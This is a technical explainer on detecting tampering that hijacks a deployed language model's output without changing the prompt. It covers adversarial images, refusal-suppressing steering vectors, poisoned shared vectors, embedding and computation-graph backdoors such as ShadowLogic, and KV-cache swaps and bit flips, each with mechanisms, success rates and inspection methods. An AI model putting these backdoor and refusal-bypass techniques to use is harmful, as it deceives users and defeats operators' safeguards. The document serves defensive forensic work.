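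A token log may show the same placeholder whatever an image contains, so the operator has to keep the image file itself. If the file matches a trusted original, such as a product photo from the company's own website, the operator can rule out tampering. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because websites routinely compress the images they host.

### How far re-encoding an image helps

Without an original, the investigator can compress the image again, or add noise to it, and see whether the answer changes. The attacker has tuned the pixels precisely, and small disturbances may spoil the effect. Wang and colleagues measured this on InternVL-2.5, with a polite refusal as the target sentence:

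| Treatment of the attacked image | Exact target, original question | Exact target, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% |
| Added noise | 89.4% | 70.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 62.0% |
| Rotation | 81.0% | 70.4% |
| Cropping to the center | 80.0% | 74.0% |

JPEG compression weakened the attack most, but about three quarters of the attacks still worked with the original question. An image may therefore contain an attack even if the model's answer stays the same after re-encoding. For unrelated questions, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.2% "across all transformations", but that figure matches their table only if it includes the untransformed images. The average success rate for the four transformations alone is 69.1%.

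These numbers probably overstate how well the check works, because Wang and colleagues did not prepare their images to withstand it. Bailey and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could include compression or noise when preparing images. They had already found that some of their images, which carried a square patch designed to work anywhere in the picture, strongly resisted both treatments. The patches had developed recognizable shapes and lettering. But a patch had to cover about half the image to work reliably, so a person would notice it.

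Re-encoding can also change a model's answer about an innocent image, especially one with small print, so a changed answer does not prove an attack. The table covers only attacked images, so before relying on this check, an operator should measure how often it changes answers about ordinary images from the same service.

### Why writers disagree about images

Invisible characters are part of the request's text, so adding them is not representation-level manipulation. It makes more sense to read "text" in the definition as everything submitted with the request, including pictures and sound, so that altered images and recordings also count as changed inputs. Read literally, the definition would cover every image, even an unaltered one, because any image changes the model's hidden states without using text. An attacker who alters an image or recording needs no access to the server's memory,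 code or files.

Writers who describe these attacks as internal manipulation are still partly right, because image vectors enter the language model without passing through a fixed vocabulary, which gives the attacker much finer control than words do. Bailey and colleagues tried informally to make an image whose vectors matched those of a text prompt, but could not get them close enough to affect the model's behavior. This suggests that images can produce internal states that text does not. Mishra and colleagues proved the same about activation steering.

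Attackers also choose pixels for their effects inside the model and name their attacks accordingly. In *Activation Manipulation Attack*, Hao, Wang and colleagues alter an image so that the model's internal activity on a harmful request resembles its activity on harmless ones. The name describes what they optimize, but they send the model only an image and text. They report 27% success on one set of harmful requests against GPT-4o, a closed model whose activations they could not edit. They also rewrite the text of the request, so their attack would fall outside this class even if the class included altered images.

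One experiment by Wang and colleagues may belong to the class, although they altered no image. In a text version of their attack, they optimized vectors in the model's embedding space and appended them to the question. The model then gave the target answer in 98% of trials, even with unrelated images. If those vectors match no token in the vocabulary, users cannot type them, and an attacker would have to insert them through the serving code.

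## Checking serving code and model files for added vectors

An attacker who controls the serving code or the model files can add a vector directly to the model's hidden states, so the request needs no hidden characters or altered pixels. Researchers developed this technique, called activation steering, for legitimate purposes. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), for example, describes a vector that makes a model more likely to refuse. Some deployments steer on purpose, so finding an added vector does not prove an attack. The inspector also has to find out who added it and whether it does more than its stated purpose.

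### How an added vector changes an answer

Steering replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength. Usually v is the difference between the average hidden states for texts with and without some property:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

If the two groups of texts are otherwise alike, most of what they share cancels out, and v points roughly from "without" to "with". Computing v this way takes only a few runs of the model and no training. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, called features. Ideally, each feature matches one concept.

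Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "Austin" and "Sacramento", and a hidden state of two numbers, which are the scores for those tokens in that order. The prompt about the state containing Dallas produces the hidden state (2, 1), which softmax turns into probabilities of 73% for "Austin" and 27% for "Sacramento".

The attacker records (0.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 3.5) for two prompts about California, and (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.5) for two about Texas. The averages are (1, 3) and (2, 1), so v = (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Adding this vector to the hidden state of the unchanged Dallas prompt gives:

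| Strength α | h′ = (2, 1) + α(−1, 2) | Probability of "Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 27% | Austin |
| 0.2 | (1.8, 1.4) | 40% | Austin |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | 62% | Sacramento |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 88% | Sacramento |

The score of "Austin" exceeds that of "Sacramento" by 1 − 3α, so the most probable answer becomes "Sacramento" once α exceeds one third. At α = 0.2 the answer is still right, so a tester who compared only answers would miss the change in the probabilities. The same vector may also leave the answer to another prompt unchanged. With the hidden state (6, 1), the scores at α = 1 would be 5 and 3, and the model would still produce "Austin". The attacker could raise α further, but in a real model a very strong vector makes the text incoherent.

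In a real model, the vector usually enters at a middle layer. Later layers can enlarge or shrink the change, so no simple formula gives the strength at which an answer flips.

The code can stop adding the vector before the model starts writing its answer and still affect that answer. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) steered only during prefill. The vector's effect stays in the cached keys and values, so an inspector who looks at the running code during decoding may find nothing active.

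### Attacks that aim to weaken a model's training

Wang and Shu (2024) described an early attack of this kind, dating from 2023, in *Trojan Activation Attack*. Their steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states of a chat model and those of a model that lacked its safety training. They assumed that the attacker releases the compromised model through a web service or a model-sharing site.

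Wang and Shu ran their main tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. Steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from 76% to 48% for Llama and from 82% to 2% for Vicuna. A text-based attack worked better on Llama, reducing refusals to 16%. Wang and Shu detected refusals by key phrases, and they acknowledge that the answers often had little practical use.

The results on truthfulness matter more for output hijacking, because the person asking those questions wants an honest answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 65% to 55% for Llama and from 29% to 25% for Vicuna. In a separate comparison of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the share fell by 10 to 11 percentage points at every size. This attack makes a model less reliable, which is a much weaker effect than making it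 state one particular falsehood.

### Vectors that nobody chose for harm

Adding a vector unrelated to refusal can also weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families in random directions. Their largest test paired 100 harmful requests with 1,000 vectors for each of several models. A second language model judged whether each answer complied and counted incoherent answers as safe.

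*The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering with random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that sparse-autoencoder features for benign concepts did comparable harm. These results come from the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The first preprint reported a range of 2% to 27%, with the features 2 to 4 percentage points worse than random vectors. The later figures are preferable, and they no longer support the claim that meaningful directions are more dangerous than random ones.

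These rates are far below the near-total compliance that Mishra and colleagues achieved with a direction chosen to suppress refusals. The random vectors were also large, comparable in length to the hidden states. The experiment therefore shows a side effect of heavy steering, which may be smaller with a much weaker vector.

An inspector cannot judge a feature's risk well from its label. In the preprint, a feature labeled "brand identity" led the model to comply with 49 of the 100 harmful requests. Features that worked on one request often failed on others, even in the same category, so a list of forbidden features would not help much. Korznikov and colleagues also combined 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same single request into one that worked much more broadly.

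*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same side effect when steering has an ordinary purpose. In one comparison on 50 harmful requests, a vector that made the model more compliant raised the success rate of an existing jailbreak method by 14 percentage points, to 34%. A vector that made the model answer in JSON, a common data format, raised the rate by 6 points. That is only three more requests, so the JSON result is weak by itself.

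### Shared steering vectors with a second effect

Vectors are small and reusable, so people can share them, along with the texts they computed them from. Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes such a package with a harmless stated purpose, such as making a model write in lowercase. The package contains pairs of texts, the finished vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector comes from the texts. The attacker has replaced 4% to 6% of the tokens in the texts, mostly with near-synonyms such as "concise" for "short". Each replacement shifts the average hidden state slightly, and the attacker picks replacements that turn the vector toward the direction that suppresses refusals.

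Recomputing the vector from the published texts doesn't reveal the attack, because the attack is in the texts themselves and the result is the same vector. Reading the texts doesn't help much, since they still look natural. Testing the vector on ordinary requests doesn't help much either. In six of the eight combinations of model and purpose, the share of answers that showed the advertised behavior stayed within 7 percentage points of the share under an honest vector, and in the other two it was higher.

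The tests covered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 harmful requests and three language models voting on each answer. The poisoned vectors led to harmful compliance in 20% to 55% of cases. Unpoisoned vectors at the same strength stayed below 11% in seven combinations of model and vector. The exception was the unpoisoned lowercase vector on Gemma, which reached 25%. It failed at its stated purpose, with only 14% of ordinary answers in lowercase, but still weakened refusals, much like the random directions in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

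An operator can remove the hidden component if the direction r that suppresses refusals is known. The operator estimates r from the average hidden states of harmless and harmful requests, then subtracts the part of v that lies along it:

v_clean = v − ((v · r) / (r · r)) r

For example, with v = (3, 1) and r = (0, 1), this gives (3, 0). Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that the correction recovered about 82% of the difference between poisoned and honest vectors without harming the advertised behavior. The lowercase vector on Llama reached 55% when poisoned and about 4% when honest, so a recovery of that size would leave roughly 13%. The correction removes only the direction that the operator estimated. If a vector made the model favor a certain product and that preference lay in a different direction, the correction would leave it almost unchanged.

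A user who wants a particular steering effect can avoid the problem by writing the texts in-house. If that is impractical, the user should test the vector on requests unrelated to its advertised purpose, including ones the model ought to refuse, and compare the answers with the unsteered model's.

### Places to inspect and who can reach them

In the cases so far, the operator knew that a vector had been added. An attacker who wants to hide one can put it in several places, each requiring different access.

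| Place | Who can reach it | What an inspector looks for | Effect on a checksum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code and hooks | Administrators, authors of installed packages, authors of code that comes with a model | Active hooks, replaced layer functions, unexplained files | None |
| Interface that accepts embeddings | Any client with access to it, and any component that turns text into embeddings for the model | Whether the interface is on, and which accounts can use it | None |
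| Embedding table and other stored vectors | The publisher, the hosting site, anyone who can write to the operator's storage | Rows or vectors that differ from a trusted copy | Mismatch |
| Computation graph | Anyone who exports, converts, hosts or stores the model file | Extra operations, constants and branches | None, if the checksum leaves out the graph |

The second column doesn't include ordinary customers who can only send text. Most of these attacks need an insider, a break-in or an operator who installs something from an untrustworthy source. The embedding interface is the exception, because an operator may open it to customers.

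### Hooks and code that comes with a model

A hook is a function that the machine-learning framework calls each time a certain layer runs. It can read or replace the layer's output, so it can steer a model by adding a single vector to that output. Researchers use hooks routinely, and some monitoring tools need them. An attacker can also add the vector without a hook by editing the layer's own function.

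Model repositories can contain code as well as weights, and some loading software runs that code if the operator allows it. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses such code. The attacker prepares small changes to the embeddings of certain words and packages them with the model. When a request matches one on the attacker's list, a hook applies these changes to the output of the embedding layer before it reaches the first transformer layer. The weights and the text of the request do not change.

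Yuan and colleagues tested 150 harmful requests on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and report an average success rate of 96%. They searched for a working change separately for each request, with about 42 attempts on average, so the rate does not show how an altered model would respond to a new request. They also sampled the answers at random, which means that a change that worked during the search may fail when a user sends the same request. When the software always picked the most probable token, the average success rate fell to 78%.

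The experiment does show that changing one number in the embedding of a key word was often enough to hijack the output, since all the later layers then worked from the altered embedding. But the successful changes were on average more than 300 times as large for Gemma as for Llama 3.1, so "imperceptible" describes the changes to some models much better than others.

An inspector should first list everything that runs when the server starts, including packages and any code from the model repository, and then look for functions that register hooks, replace a layer's function or load arrays of numbers with no documented purpose. A steering vector must contain as many numbers as the hidden state, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so an unexplained array of that length deserves attention. Finding no such array proves little, because the code could assemble the vector from smaller pieces or download it.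 Wang and Shu recommend checking that a deployed model contains no additional files. This check is easy but misses edits to existing files.

Configuration settings that allow a model repository to run its own code, load plug-ins or apply a steering file should be off unless someone can explain why they need to be on. If they have to stay on, the operator should pin the code to the exact version the inspector read, since an update can add a hook.

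For the clean re-run, the tester should replace any code from the model repository along with the model files. A tester who installs trusted serving software but keeps the same model folder may load the malicious hook again and get the same wrong answer.

### Embeddings that do not match the text

Some serving software can accept embeddings in place of text. This is useful when another program has already processed the input, but it also allows input vectors that don't come from the model's vocabulary. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes attacks that keep the weights frozen and optimize such vectors without limiting their size. The vectors that Wang and colleagues appended to questions would also work through this interface.

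If a customer sends the altered embeddings, the customer is the attacker and the case resembles a jailbreak with much finer control. The user can become the victim when a component between the user and the model converts the text to embeddings, because whoever controls that component can receive an ordinary question, log it correctly and send the model vectors that mean something else. A text filter in front of the component would not detect the change, which happens after the filter runs.

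An attacker can also alter the embedding table in the model file. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), which predates today's chat models, describes a backdoor that changes no weights except the row for one rare trigger word. The altered row keeps its original length, so a check for unusually large vectors would miss it. Tests that never use the word would also miss it, because the model never reads that row as input.

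Both kinds of tampering leave a mismatch between a token and its vector. An operator who logs token IDs can look up their rows in a trusted copy of the embedding table, apply the model's fixed scaling, if any, and compare the result with the vectors that enter the first layer. The two should match except for rounding. Yuan and colleagues suggest a related defense that replaces each incoming vector with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary. This doesn't require logged tokens, but if tampering has moved a vector closer to a different token's vector than to the original, the defense will substitute the wrong token. Neither method suits image inputs, because their vectors have no entry in the table.

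Weight files can also hold constant vectors called biases, which some layers add to their output at every position. Changing a bias in a layer that writes to the hidden state therefore has the same effect as a steering hook, with no extra code. Many language models use no biases in these layers, so an inspector should compare the names and sizes of all stored arrays with the published design and investigate any mismatch.

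### Altered computation graphs

A computation graph lists the operations a model performs and the order in which data passes through them. Formats such as ONNX, TensorFlow and OpenVINO store the graph together with the weights, so a model can run without its original code. An attacker can add operations to the graph, even though these formats have a reputation for safety because loading them doesn't run arbitrary programs.

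HiddenLayer (2024), an AI security software company, announced this kind of attack under the name ShadowLogic. In its first demonstration on a language model, HiddenLayer altered the graph of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini so that a trigger phrase in the prompt made the model output a fixed sentence. The added operations replaced the tokens the model would otherwise have output. This lets the attacker control the exact words, which neither random steering nor Wang and Shu's attack allows.

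In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the same method to put a refusal-suppressing vector into Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B. With the trigger phrase, the success rate on harmful requests rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 Mini and 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The published procedure multiplies each hidden state by the vector and subtracts the result, so the change depends on the state, although the text describes the vector as an addition to the hidden states. Answers took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on a base of 400, so an operator would be unlikely to notice the delay.

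Both of these attacks need the phrase in the prompt, so the prompt is not strictly "unchanged". The altered graph in *ShadowLogic* also deletes the phrase from the tokens before the model processes them. The phrase may therefore be missing from a log taken further inside the model, even though it still appears in a log of the incoming tokens.

The attack in *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) needs no trigger phrase. It targets Phi-4 running as an agent that can fetch web pages. When the model begins to write a web address in a tool call, the added operations insert the address of the attacker's server, which records the request and passes it on to the real site. The user asks an ordinary question and receives the expected page. The altered graph tracks its progress by writing values into the KV cache, so in this case tampering with the model file also tampers with the cached state.

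This attack closely matches output hijacking with an unchanged prompt, but the evidence is a vendor's demonstration on one model, without a success rate. Its results are also easier to observe than a false statement in an answer, because the wrong address appears in the tool call even if the user never sees it. An operator who logs tool calls can compare each address with the one in the request.

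A viewer such as Netron shows a graph's operations and connections, and HiddenLayer used such a viewer to display its own changes. A graph deserves a closer look if it has additional branches from the input to the output, comparisons with particular token numbers, or constants that the published design lacks. Comparing the graph automatically with a trusted one is more dependable, because a person cannot reliably check thousands of operations by eye, and Schulz and colleagues disguised their trigger condition as an ordinary matrix multiplication.

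This comparison is still necessary after fine-tuning a suspicious model. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) reports a test of a small image classifier with a graph backdoor that worked on 100% of triggered images. The backdoor still worked on 100% after further training on clean data, and it survived conversion to two other formats. Clean training effectively erased a backdoor that had been trained into the weights, reducing its success rate from 74% to 36%, the same as the untouched model's score. Schulz and colleagues consider the same persistence plausible for language models but did not test it.

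### What file hashes can establish

A hash comparison shows whether a file is identical to a reference copy. The comparison has to cover everything that affects the computation: the weights, the graph, the configuration, the tokenizer, the serving code and any steering vectors. Schulz and colleagues note that a checksum of the weights alone misses their attack, and they recommend hashing the full graph and maintaining a public registry of hashes for trusted models.

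Comparing files with a reference copy can't reveal a malicious vector that is also in the reference copy, and checking a publisher's signature has the same limit. The certificate in the study by Aidakhmetov and colleagues is an extreme case, because every number in the package was correct and the vector was still malicious.

A mismatch does not always indicate an attack. When the operator fine-tunes a model, the weights and their hash change, but the structure of the graph should normally stay the same, so comparing graphs can still expose an added operation. Converting a model file can also rearrange its graph without any attack. The operator should check the original file before converting it, then keep the hash of the converted file as the new reference. If only a converted file exists, the operator can convert a trusted original with the same version of the same tool and compare the two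 graphs.

A change in behavior after conversion doesn't prove tampering either. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of a program that optimizes ONNX graphs, in which optimization raised or lowered the accuracy of nearly 30% of the image classifiers.

File hashes also do not detect changes made in memory, so a program can load untouched files and then register a hook without changing any hash. The inspector can look for such a hook by giving the same tokens to the running model and to a clean copy, then comparing the hidden states layer by layer. Before the layer with the added vector, the states should agree except for rounding. If the code adds the same vector at every position, the difference h′ − h immediately after that layer is αv for every token. In the toy example at strength 0.5, the difference is (1.5, 2) − (2, 1) = (−0.5, 1), and it would be the same for every other prompt.

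In later layers, the differences vary from token to token because those layers have processed them. The first layer where the hidden states differ therefore shows the inspector where to look in the code. The inspector has to record the states after all hooks have run, preferably with a tool from outside the suspect software, since a program that can alter hidden states can also report false ones. If the code acts only on certain requests, the comparison has to use one of those requests, ideally with the logged tokens of the suspicious answer.

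## Checking cached state for tampering in memory

An attacker can write to the KV cache while the server is running without changing the serving code or model files. File hashes don't reveal this, but the model and the tokens determine the cached keys and values, so an inspector can check them. The inspector saves the suspect cache, runs the logged tokens (the prompt plus any answer so far) through a clean copy of the model, and compares the two sets of keys and values. Without tampering, they should match except for rounding.

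A single altered entry can cause many mismatches, because the change affects the higher layers of every token the model processes afterward. The inspector should therefore start with the lowest layer that has a mismatch, where a difference cannot be a side effect of another altered entry. A long run of wrong tokens in that layer suggests that someone pasted in another text's cache, while one wrong number suggests a flipped bit.

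### Replacing part of the cache with another text's

In their espresso experiment, which they call "History Swapping", Ganesh and colleagues replaced the most recent part of the cache with the same number of positions from the beginning of a second cache. They had prepared the second cache by running the same model on a prompt about stars.

The experiment covered four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three target lengths. The swap came 20%, 40% or 60% of the way to the target length and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache. It affected every layer, only the first quarter or only the last quarter. The topic clearly changed in 64 of the 324 possible configurations, or about 20%.

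All 64 successes were among the 108 configurations that overwrote every layer, a success rate of about 59%. None of the other 216 changed the topic. According to the introduction, overwriting later layers can consistently redirect the text, but the results contradict this. Partial swaps probably failed because the untouched layers still held the espresso text and kept steering the output back to it.

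Even 59% may be too low, because some answers probably ended before the swap. With a target of 4,096 tokens, the latest swap was due at about token 2,458, but three quarters of the answers at that setting had 2,139 tokens or fewer. Model size made little difference. Full-layer swaps succeeded in 17 of 27 configurations on the largest model and 15 of 27 on the smallest.

The hijacks took three forms. In some runs the model switched to stars at once and stayed there. In others it alternated between stars and coffee. In delayed hijacks, it wrote about espresso for a long stretch before abruptly changing the subject. In other runs, the text became repetitive or incoherent without reaching the new topic.

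Replacing more of the cache changed the kind of effect, not just its strength. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model that varied only the amount replaced, 25% produced a delayed hijack, 50% made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and 75% switched the topic immediately. An attacker could not easily predict which of these a given swap would produce.

In that last run, the model wrote about nebulae, supernovae and black holes, then ended with a summary table of espresso variables. Ganesh and colleagues saw similar summary tables across their runs, whether or not the topic changed. They conclude that the model determines some of an answer's structure early. The swap replaced only the most recent positions, so the prompt and the beginning of the answer were still in the cache.

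Some unsuccessful swaps also left visible traces. When the researchers overwrote only the last quarter of the layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, it reached item 8 of a numbered list and then repeated items 6, 7 and 8. The same swap in the first quarter of the layers did not disturb the list. A repeated number is weak evidence of tampering, since models also make such mistakes without it, but an operator who notices one might save the cache before it disappears.

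Recomputing the first layer would have exposed every successful swap, since all of them overwrote that layer. This check takes little compute because first-layer entries do not depend on earlier tokens. But Ganesh and colleagues did not test a swap that replaces every layer except the first, so a clean first layer would not rule out tampering.

The experiment used only one pair of topics, in single-turn conversations with unquantized models. It measured whether the subject changed, which is a much weaker effect than making a model state a chosen falsehood, so it gives no success rate for targeted attacks.

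### Damaging cached keys

A cruder attack damages the cache without supplying another text. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) added random noise to cached keys, set them to zero or rotated them. Each change alters how well later queries match those keys.

In the earlier attention example, the query at "is" had scores of 2, 1 and 0 against "Dallas", "capital" and "of". Setting the key of "Dallas" to zero lowers its score to 0, and the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The model now draws mostly on "capital", though "Dallas" still contributes. Rotating a key changes its direction but not its length. If the key of "Dallas" had pointed in the same direction as the query, rotating it by 45 degrees would lower its score from 2 to about 1.4.

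For a query q, a change δ to a key shifts the attention score by q·δ/√d, where d is the length of the key. The shift is at most ‖q‖‖δ‖/√d, so small changes to keys cause small changes in attention scores. Hossain and colleagues claim a similar limit for next-token scores, but their proof leaves out the value vectors and the later layers, so it supports only the limit on attention scores.

The damage was severe in some tests. Strong noise reduced the score on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question within a passage, from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100, and reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence from 91.0% to 69.5%. The noise went into the third layer, which Hossain and colleagues describe as mid-level, so the model was probably much smaller than a current chat model.

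Other tests showed little or no effect. Zeroing keys in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not reduce its accuracy at predicting the next token. In one comparison on GPT-2 Medium, eight of nine combinations of layer and strength changed nothing. Two agent setups also performed as well as before, though one had a success rate of 0% to begin with and could not have done worse. Hossain and colleagues attribute the agent results partly to the feedback that agents receive.

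These experiments show that damaged keys can ruin an answer, but they measure lost accuracy, which is closer to sabotage than to hijacking. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker already has access to the cache, an assumption they say may not hold in a well-isolated deployment.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

Hardware faults can change a cache one bit at a time. BF16, a common format for cached numbers, uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. An ordinary number in this format has the value

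± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

where E and F are the whole numbers stored in the exponent and fraction bits. The number 0.75 equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5, so E is 126 and F is 64. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.754 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to E, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. For numbers of 2 or more, that bit is already 1, so flipping it makes them practically zero.

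Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a cached number changes it by less than 1%, so someone checking the cache by recomputing it could mistake the change for rounding error. A checksum recorded when the server first fills the cache would reveal the change.

### A single flip that forces a label

A single bit flip in a cached value vector can make a model choose a particular label for almost any question. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky et al., 2025) showed this on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four tasks. Three of the tasks used multiple-choice questions, and the fourth was to classify questions by type.

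The attacker in this study knows the architecture of the victim's model but has neither its fine-tuned weights nor its training data. The attacker can prepare the attack on a public model with the same architecture. Some numbers in the value vectors are large regardless of the text, and they tend to stay large after fine-tuning, so a flip that works on the public model usually works on the victim's.

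In 85 of 95 combinations of model, task and target label, the flip made the model choose the target label on every test question. The lowest success rate was 97%. These rates include questions for which the model would have chosen that label anyway, about a quarter of them if a task has four evenly used options. Al Nahian and colleagues also report only the candidate flip that did best on the test questions themselves, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

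Forcing one label is also much easier than controlling a sentence. An enormous number in a value vector can outweigh everything else in the attention output, so the model produces much the same result for every question. In a test that checks only a single label, this would look like precise control. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped the highest exponent bit while a model was writing ordinary prose, and the text became incoherent or repetitive in 127 of 150 trials. They used a different number format from CacheTrap and chose the numbers to corrupt at random, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, CacheTrap's success rates don't show that one flip can dictate a false answer in prose.

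### A flip in a block that many requests read

CacheTrap flips a bit in the cache of one request, so the effect ends with that request. If the flip is in a block shared through prefix caching, it affects every later request that reuses the block. When an application uses one system prompt for all its users, a single flip can affect all of them.

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured this by flipping bits in software, in a value vector of the shared prefix, on a server running vLLM with Qwen3-8B. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bits in the BF16 format. Depending on the bit, the output changed for between 20% and 92% of requests. The text collapsed in 176 of the 2,400 trials, all with flips in the upper three exponent bits. Flips in the other 13 bits almost always left fluent answers. In one example, the flip changed helium to oxygen in the answer.

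The outputs for requests that began with a different prefix did not change in any of 120 trials. The researchers also sent 100 requests in a row through each of 240 corrupted caches, and the effect was as strong at the end as at the beginning. The server never replaced the corrupted block during these runs.

A changed answer may still be correct, so these rates do not measure how much harm a flip does. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, therefore scored the answers. They flipped either the highest fraction bit or the sign bit at 30 random places in the shared prefix. The table shows the results for the fraction bit, per 10,000 requests that the model answers correctly without a flip. The sign bit gave similar results.

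| Task | Answers that change | Answers that become wrong | Share of changes that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP+) | 1,300 | 29 | 2.3% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 6,400 | 380 | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 53 | 31 | 59% |

A flip rarely changes a trivia answer, but when it does, the new answer is usually wrong. A program or chain of reasoning, by contrast, can change in wording and still reach the right result. The trivia figure is probably too high because automatic scoring rejected some answers that were only misspelled or reworded. When the researchers read the changes themselves, they judged 47% of them harmful. Nearly half of the wrong multiple-choice answers also lacked a required closing tag, which a simple format check would catch.

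The software in these tests always picked the most probable token, so a flip could change an answer only where two tokens were almost tied. Harm was concentrated on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question without any flip and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all 204 harmful cases. An operator can use the same sampling to estimate how exposed a service is, if someone can score the answers.

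Ordinary variation in batching causes some of the same damage as a flip. Grouping the requests into different batches changed 11% of the programming answers but made none wrong, while a flip changed 13%. On the multiple-choice questions, different batches made 1.5% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 3.8% under a flip. A wrong answer from a corrupted block therefore looks like an ordinary mistake, and Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead of the outputs.

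They also tested a system prompt that forbade medical advice, using 100 requests written for the test. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused as required and then made a medical claim anyway. These failures all occurred on just two requests, so the test shows that a flip can weaken an operator's rule but gives little idea of how often it would.

The total harm grows with the number of requests that read the damaged block, which depends on the service's traffic. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite one cloud provider's records, in which 99% of cached blocks had their last use within 97 seconds, but the server reused system prompt blocks for up to 20 hours. The attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers contain.

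### How far anyone has done this physically

Both shared-block studies simulated the flips in software and assumed that an attacker could choose which bit to flip. The proposed physical method is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows, and reading one row repeatedly and very rapidly can disturb the charges in neighboring rows. A program can use this to change memory it has no permission to write to.

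*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated such flips on the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor with GDDR6 memory. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors, and argues that error-correcting memory does not fully protect against them. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that error correction still turns most flips into detectable errors. They also note that nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on processors with HBM, the memory in many large data-center accelerators.

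Al Nahian and colleagues report that they used GPUHammer on an A6000 to physically flip the exact KV cache bit that CacheTrap had selected in Llama 3.1, and that the model then chose the target label every time. A flip took at most 32 milliseconds, well within the 226 milliseconds of prefill. However, they label the bits inconsistently. They give the highest exponent bit an index that normally belongs to the sign bit, and the one flip they describe as reproducible appears to be in another part of the floating-point value. The claim is plausible but needs independent replication.

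To attack a shared block, an attacker would first have to find out that the server has cached the target prefix, which researchers have done by measuring response times. The attacker would also have to flip a suitable bit, which is possible for some bits on some hardware. The flip would have to land in a long-lived shared block, which nobody has demonstrated. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a patch, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

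### Whether the attacker could simply edit the reply

Attackers can reach a server's memory by different routes, though *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) groups overwriting and bit flips together as tampering that requires runtime access. Some routes let an attacker change the reply directly, which may make tampering with the cache unnecessary, but others do not reach the reply.

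| Route to the cache | Access the attacker needs | Could the same access change the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the cache of a running server | Control of the serving program or its machine | Yes, more easily and with exact wording |
| Altering a stored cache, or one in transit between machines | Write access to the storage or the connection | Not if the reply takes another path |
| Flipping bits from another account on the same graphics processor | An ordinary account and vulnerable memory | Not unless the attacker also gains higher privileges |

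An attacker who controls the serving program is usually better off editing the reply than tampering with the cache. Editing always works and gives full control of the wording, whereas full-layer History Swapping, a cache attack, changed the topic in 59% of configurations and sometimes produced gibberish. But an operator who logs both the generated tokens and the finished reply can detect an edit, because the two no longer match. After a cache swap they still match, because the model generated the hijacked text.

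The objection is weaker for stored caches. A storage system that holds only keys and values may never handle the text of a reply, so an intruder there could not edit it. Ganesh and colleagues include this case in their threat model, along with systems that send cached vectors between a protected processor and an unprotected one, but they tested neither. They swapped the cache in the middle of an answer, while a stored cache is usually waiting for the next request or the next turn of a conversation. They leave multi-turn conversations to later work.

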